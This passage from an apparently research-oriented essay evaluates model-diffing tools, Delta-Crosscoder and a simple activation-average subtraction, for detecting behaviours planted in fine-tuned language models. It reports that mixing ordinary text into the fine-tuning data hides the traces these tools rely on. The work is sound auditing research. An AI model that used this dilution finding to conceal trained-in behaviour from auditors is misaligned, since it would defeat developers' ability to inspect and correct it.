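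Delta-Crosscoder solved all ten. An earlier crosscoder that reserves some features for content the models share solved six, and two plainer crosscoders solved four or five (the paper gives both numbers for one of them). Ten models is a small sample, and six of them came from one family of experiments. Delta-Crosscoder beat the earlier crosscoder on four models and lost on none, but under a simple sign test, a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

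A method that finds nothing in a model with a planted behaviour has produced a false negative, though Kassem and colleagues call such failures of the other methods false positives. They give better evidence about false alarms when they remark that in most models only the top-ranked of the three candidate features affected the behaviour. This suggests that a person who investigated all three would often waste two investigations.

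They also ran a null test on two identical copies of a Llama model. The relative decoder norms of the reserved features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so none stood out as exclusive to one copy. The method passed, but identical copies have identical activations, so there was no difference to misinterpret. A harder control would continue training one copy on ordinary text. This would shift its activations without adding the behaviour, and is much closer to what happens between two checkpoints.

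### When the planted change is too easy to find

The ten solved models may have been easy cases. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models of the same four kinds, with 1 to 32 billion weights, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on 10,000 pieces of random text unrelated to the fine-tuning, averaged each version's activations at each of the first five tokens, and subtracted one version's averages from the other's.

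The difference alone revealed much of what the model had trained on. Adding it to the activations as the model wrote made the text resemble the training data. An AI agent that could see these results and ask five questions identified the general topic of the training data in 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but not see the results did so in 39%. In a comparison on four kinds of planted behaviour, this simple subtraction did about as well as Delta-Crosscoder on three and better on the fourth, a preference for cats.

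These models can't show that a crosscoder is necessary. Subtracting averages is the simple baseline to compare it against, as the total size of the weights was for grokking detectors.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a topic, so the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. When they replaced this part of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's, the fine-tuned model got worse on the fine-tuning data. Two of the three models tested got slightly better on ordinary text, as expected if the constant signal were a by-product of narrow training.

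Broader training leaves a less clear signal. Models fine-tuned to chat showed few or no traces. Mixing ordinary text into the narrow dataset also reduced the traces, and even one ordinary example for every ten narrow ones had a marked effect. When the two were mixed equally, no agent reliably identified the topic. Mixing sometimes made models learn the planted facts less well, as in the smallest Llama model.

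Varying the mixing ratio lets testers make the test harder in controlled steps. They could plant the same behaviour at several ratios, confirm each time that the model has learned it, and report the ratio at which each tool stops finding it. A tool that succeeds only on pure datasets would be a poor choice for pretraining, where the data for a new skill is mixed with other data.

Developers are in a better position to run such tests than outside researchers. To get a known answer for comparisons like those Anthropic made during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a developer can copy a checkpoint partway through a run and continue training both copies on the same data, adding a small amount of planted material to one. The unaltered copy shows how much change a tool reports from ordinary drift, so the developer can tell what the planted behaviour adds in the other. Since both copies start from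 the same weights, the developer pays only for the training after the split.
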